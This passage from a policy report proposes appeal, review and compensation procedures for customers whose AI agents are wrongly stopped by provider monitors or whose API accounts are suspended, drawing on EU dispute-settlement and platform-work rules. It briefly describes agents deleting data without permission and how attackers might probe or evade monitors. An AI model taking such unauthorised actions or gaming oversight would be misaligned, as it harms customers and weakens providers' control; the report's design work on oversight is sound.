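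Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either, because the decisions aren't binding. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks what platforms do afterwards. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports from the body's 2025 data that content ended up as User Rights had recommended in 64.9% of cases, including near 90% at TikTok and around 13% at Meta. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta. Some of the article's writers work for User Rights, and the others work for a company that sells moderation software. The head of Appeals Centre Europe told Gazeta Prawna (*Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc*) that platforms had implemented about half of its decisions in the previous year, but the centre later reported that it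 still doesn't get consistent data.

Outside researchers completed the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* in November 2026. The study concludes that the system works but depends on better cooperation and clearer rules. The Commission is now evaluating the whole DSA. It aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

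For AI providers, the most promising part is that User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform before any ruling, and the platform can then reverse its own decision. This settled 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases. An API customer's explanation could be even more useful, because the provider often lacks information the customer can supply, such as a client's written permission for a security test.

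An outside body would suit long suspensions, where the customer may otherwise have to appeal to a company that has already rejected its explanation. It would not work for a stopped run. The body would also need access to the flagged requests and the power to make binding decisions. Otherwise, API customers could end up with many wins by default too.

Providers would have to decide who pays for appeals. Sullivan and colleagues argue that free disputes encourage quantity over quality, though they write from an industry partnership of platforms, which pay for these disputes. The Commission's first draft would have charged users a fee and refunded it if they won, but the bodies compete for users and none charges them a fee now. A refundable fee of perhaps $50 still seems reasonable for a business, and it would discourage someone with thousands of spam accounts from appealing every ban.

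### The Platform Work Directive

Directive 2024/2831 protects people who work through apps, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Losing an account can cost them their income, as it can for a freelancer who depends on an API. The directive requires the following:

- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.
- If software made or supported the decision, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day it takes effect.
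- The worker must be able to discuss the decision with a contact person who has the training and authority to do so.
- If the worker requests a review, the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or offer compensation where correction is impossible. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, which may mean changing the software.

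The platform's deadline for replying can fall after its deadline for correcting a mistake. A courier who requests a review ten days after a suspension may get the reply on day 24, ten days after the platform should have corrected any mistake.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a courier's rights depend on whether their country has passed that law and what it contains. It is too early to know how many reviews will succeed.

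The directive doesn't cover API customers, but its rule about who makes the decision would work well for account suspensions. A provider could still restrict an account automatically during a suspected attack, if a person decided within a day whether to suspend it. The directive also requires platforms to let the people who oversee their systems override the systems' decisions, and protects those people from dismissal for doing so. A reviewer at an AI provider would need the same freedom, because clearing a dangerous customer could damage the reviewer's career much more than rejecting an honest one.

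The rules on correction and compensation also allow for mistakes that a platform can't undo, which are a common problem when an agent is stopped. But two weeks is far too slow for agents, and the human-decision rule applies to accounts, so it wouldn't help a customer whose task is stopped but whose account stays open.

### Separate procedures for misalignment and misuse

All three systems treat the affected person as accused of something, or at least treat someone else as having a better claim to decide. That fits a misuse flag but not a misalignment flag, which is raised over the model's behavior rather than the user's.

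This points to two procedures. The table is a proposal based on who holds the missing information, and no provider offers all of it:

| | Misalignment stop | Misuse block or suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the customer authorise this action? | Is someone trying to cause harm? |
| Who decides | A named person at the customer | A person at the provider, then an outside body for long suspensions |
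| What the customer learns | The flagged action and the permission that seemed to be missing | The rule, and enough requests to identify the work |
| During the review | The provider keeps the run ready to resume | The restriction stays, but covers as little of the account as possible |
| Target time | Minutes | Hours if a product is offline, otherwise days |

The customer's authority has limits even in a misalignment case. A retailer can confirm that it wanted its own records deleted, but it can't authorise an agent to delete a supplier's. Clearing a misalignment flag should therefore leave any misuse flag in place. Otherwise, an attacker could approve their own attack by saying the agent had followed instructions.

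In a misuse case, the customer is the suspect and shouldn't be able to clear the flag, but it can still supply evidence. If the suspect is an end user of a developer's product, the developer may be a useful witness, though it has a commercial reason to defend a paying user.

Several ideas below come from the Santa Clara Principles, content moderation standards that civil society groups and academics published in 2018 and expanded in 2021. The principles were written for social media, and this report extends them to agents. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies protect good-faith safety researchers from account suspensions. This would help those researchers, whom monitors often flag, but most customers who are wrongly stopped aren't doing safety research.

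### A specific reason

Under the Santa Clara Principles, a company should tell users which content it acted on, which rule it applied and how it detected the content. An honest customer needs this information to appeal.

Providers can fairly reply that giving reasons for a block helps attackers. But giving an honest developer the ID of a single blocked request reveals almost nothing new, because an attacker would already know which request failed.

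The concern is stronger for suspensions based on many requests. Suppose an attacker sends 60 harmful requests and the monitor flags 40. An attacker who saw the complete list could work out which 20 went unnoticed and reuse their wording. The provider could instead list only five of the 40, which would probably be enough for an honest security tester to recognise a client's project and send the contract. The provider could keep the classifier's scores and thresholds secret.

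The Santa Clara Principles allow a company to withhold notice in some cases, such as spam or malware, if its published rules set out those exceptions. A provider could make similar exceptions for a few very dangerous subjects. Withholding notice for every flag labelled "cyber" would be much harder to justify.

For a misalignment stop, a sentence such as "the agent deleted customer records, and the conversation contained no clear permission" would be enough. The provider could write this without showing the developer the model's hidden reasoning.

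### Resuming the work

OpenAI already lets people in its apps review a pause and continue. An API version could work as follows:

1. The provider freezes the conversation and sends the developer a link.
2. A person with an approver's role logs in and reads the flagged action.
3. That person confirms what was authorised, or ends the run.
4. The provider adds the confirmation to the conversation, so that the monitor can take it into account.
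5. The developer's software checks the state of its own systems and continues.

The fourth step matters because a long job may repeat the same action. In the migration, after confirmation that "move" included deletion, the monitor should not pause the job again at batch 70.

To keep developers from automating the approval, the provider could require a second factor at login, such as a code on the approver's phone, and withdraw the feature from accounts that approve every pause within a second. The provider can't prevent a tired employee from clicking "continue" without reading. If only the employer's data is at risk, that may be acceptable, since the employer chose the approver. For actions that could seriously affect other people, the provider could require approval from a second person who isn't responsible for finishing the task.

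Sometimes a review will come too late to help. If the provider pauses a trading agent for ten minutes, the chance to trade may be gone. For such work, the customer would need to agree with the provider in advance on what the agent may do. YouTube similarly warns uploaders of likely copyright claims before they publish. A developer could submit a migration plan and learn that its deletions need explicit permission. Such a check would be risky where the monitor is looking for misuse, because attackers could use it to test their wording.

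### Urgent human review

In a misuse case, the customer can't restart the work and needs someone at the provider to do it. The Santa Clara Principles call for a reviewer who took no part in the original decision, and suggest faster appeals for time-sensitive content. A fast appeal also seems clearly warranted when suspending an API account takes a product offline.

Human review of appeals would take far fewer staff than human review of every ban. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, the work would take 950,000 hours, or about 1,050 full-time reviewers at 900 hours each. Spending fifteen minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals from that period would take only about 110 reviewers. Urgent cases involving paying API organisations are presumably a small fraction of those appeals. To keep everyone from calling their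 appeal urgent, the provider could require a verified business and evidence that a live product has stopped working.

The quality of human review may be a larger problem. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims, compared with 0.54% of automated ones. People may have handled the harder cases, so this doesn't prove that they were less accurate, but it is a reason not to assume that human involvement guarantees accuracy. Anthropic's team reviewed the signals before it suspended Belo, and still had to apologise. The reviewer on appeal therefore needs the customer's explanation as well as the transcript, and a short call with the customer might settle more than rereading the transcript would.

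ZDR creates a different problem, because the provider may have no transcript. Appeals Centre Europe usually rules for the user when a platform sends nothing, but if the provider always did the same for its customers, an attacker could choose ZDR and win every appeal. Always ruling against the customer would make hospitals and banks lose appeals because they had protected their data.

One solution is for the provider to keep only a hash of the text that the monitor flags. If the customer appeals, it can submit its own copy, and a matching hash would show that the copy is identical to the flagged text. The provider could also encrypt the model's hidden reasoning and send it to the customer to store and return on appeal. The customer would give up some privacy, but only for the disputed work and only by choice. This wouldn't help a company whose key had been stolen, because the thief would have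 the only copy. The existing systems don't help much in such cases either. Appeals Centre Europe excludes hacked accounts, and Eder and colleagues report that the Hungarian dispute body has also rejected cases involving them.

### Correcting the record

Because providers count flags, a false one can cause harm long after the work resumes. Suppose a provider suspends accounts at 25 flags, and a security consultancy has 20, of which reviewers have cleared 18. The consultancy will be suspended after five more flags if cleared flags still count, or after 23 more if they don't.

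After Appeals Centre Europe found that a Romanian user's post had not broken TikTok's hate speech rules, it recommended that TikTok restore the post and also remove the strike from the account, and TikTok did both. When YouTube removes a faulty reference file, it releases every claim that depended on that file. If an AI provider discovers that an update made its classifier flag CVs as hacking requests, it could likewise find and clear all the resulting flags without waiting for appeals.

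When an appeal succeeds, the provider can exclude the flag from the automatic count but keep it where a human investigator can read it. If the provider erased cleared flags instead, a patient attacker could win one plausible appeal after another and keep a clean record. The provider should also send the correction to anyone it told about the flag, such as a developer that closed an end user's account because of it.

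### Compensation

The Platform Work Directive's rule on compensation is an attractive model for stopped agents, since a provider often can't give back the lost time. But full compensation would be hard to administer because the provider can't easily check a claim that a ten-minute interruption cost $30,000.

A fixed credit would avoid most of this. If the monitor wrongly stops 0.1% of runs and the provider pays $500 for each wrongful stop, the cost averages $0.50 per run, or $5 at an error rate of 1%. Customers would still have a reason to keep backups, because $500 wouldn't cover a large loss.

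Some customers might run harmless jobs that look suspicious to collect the credit, so the provider would need to cap payments, perhaps at a share of the customer's usual spending. An outside body could decide disputed claims, and the 65-day wait would matter much less for a credit than for restarting a task.

Compensation could also make a provider too reluctant to stop real attacks, which is a serious objection for biological and cyber misuse, where one missed case could do more harm than thousands of wrongful stops. In those areas, it might be better to refund the interrupted work and pay the larger credit only when the provider misses its own review deadline, which would encourage faster reviews without discouraging flags.

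### Published error rates and independent audits

The 2021 version of the Santa Clara Principles encourages companies to publish data on the accuracy of their systems and to open those systems to outside audits. Developers need this data to compare providers and plan their own precautions.

Appeal success rates could mislead, though, because they cover only decisions that people chose to contest. This applies to the 67% of Content ID disputes won and the 59% of decisions overturned by Appeals Centre Europe. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) gives a similar figure, reporting that platforms reversed about 30% of 165 million contested moderation decisions. A provider with an excellent monitor and a generous appeals team could look worse on these measures than one that rejects every appeal.

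The provider would do better to have people label a random sample of its flags, and to report the share that were wrong and the number of wrongful stops per million legitimate runs. It should give separate figures for groups such as security and biology customers, because an average would hide most of the errors that affect them. Attackers would learn little from these figures, since the provider wouldn't have to publish what its monitor misses. Traffic from customers with zero data retention (ZDR) would be missing from the sample unless some of them volunteered their records.

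The provider would still be judging its own mistakes, which is the main reason for an audit. Giving auditors access to customers' conversations raises privacy problems, and a sample of flagged biology requests may be dangerous. But an auditor could learn a lot without that access by opening ordinary accounts and running jobs it knows are legitimate.

If the auditor runs 10,000 realistic tasks and the monitor wrongly stops ten, the estimated rate of wrongful stops is 0.1%, and the true rate for tasks of that kind is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%. At $5 a task, the test would cost $50,000. The provider shouldn't know which accounts belong to the auditor, because it could treat them more leniently. But it would have to agree to the test beforehand, because an auditor imitating a security firm's work might otherwise lose its accounts for cyber abuse.
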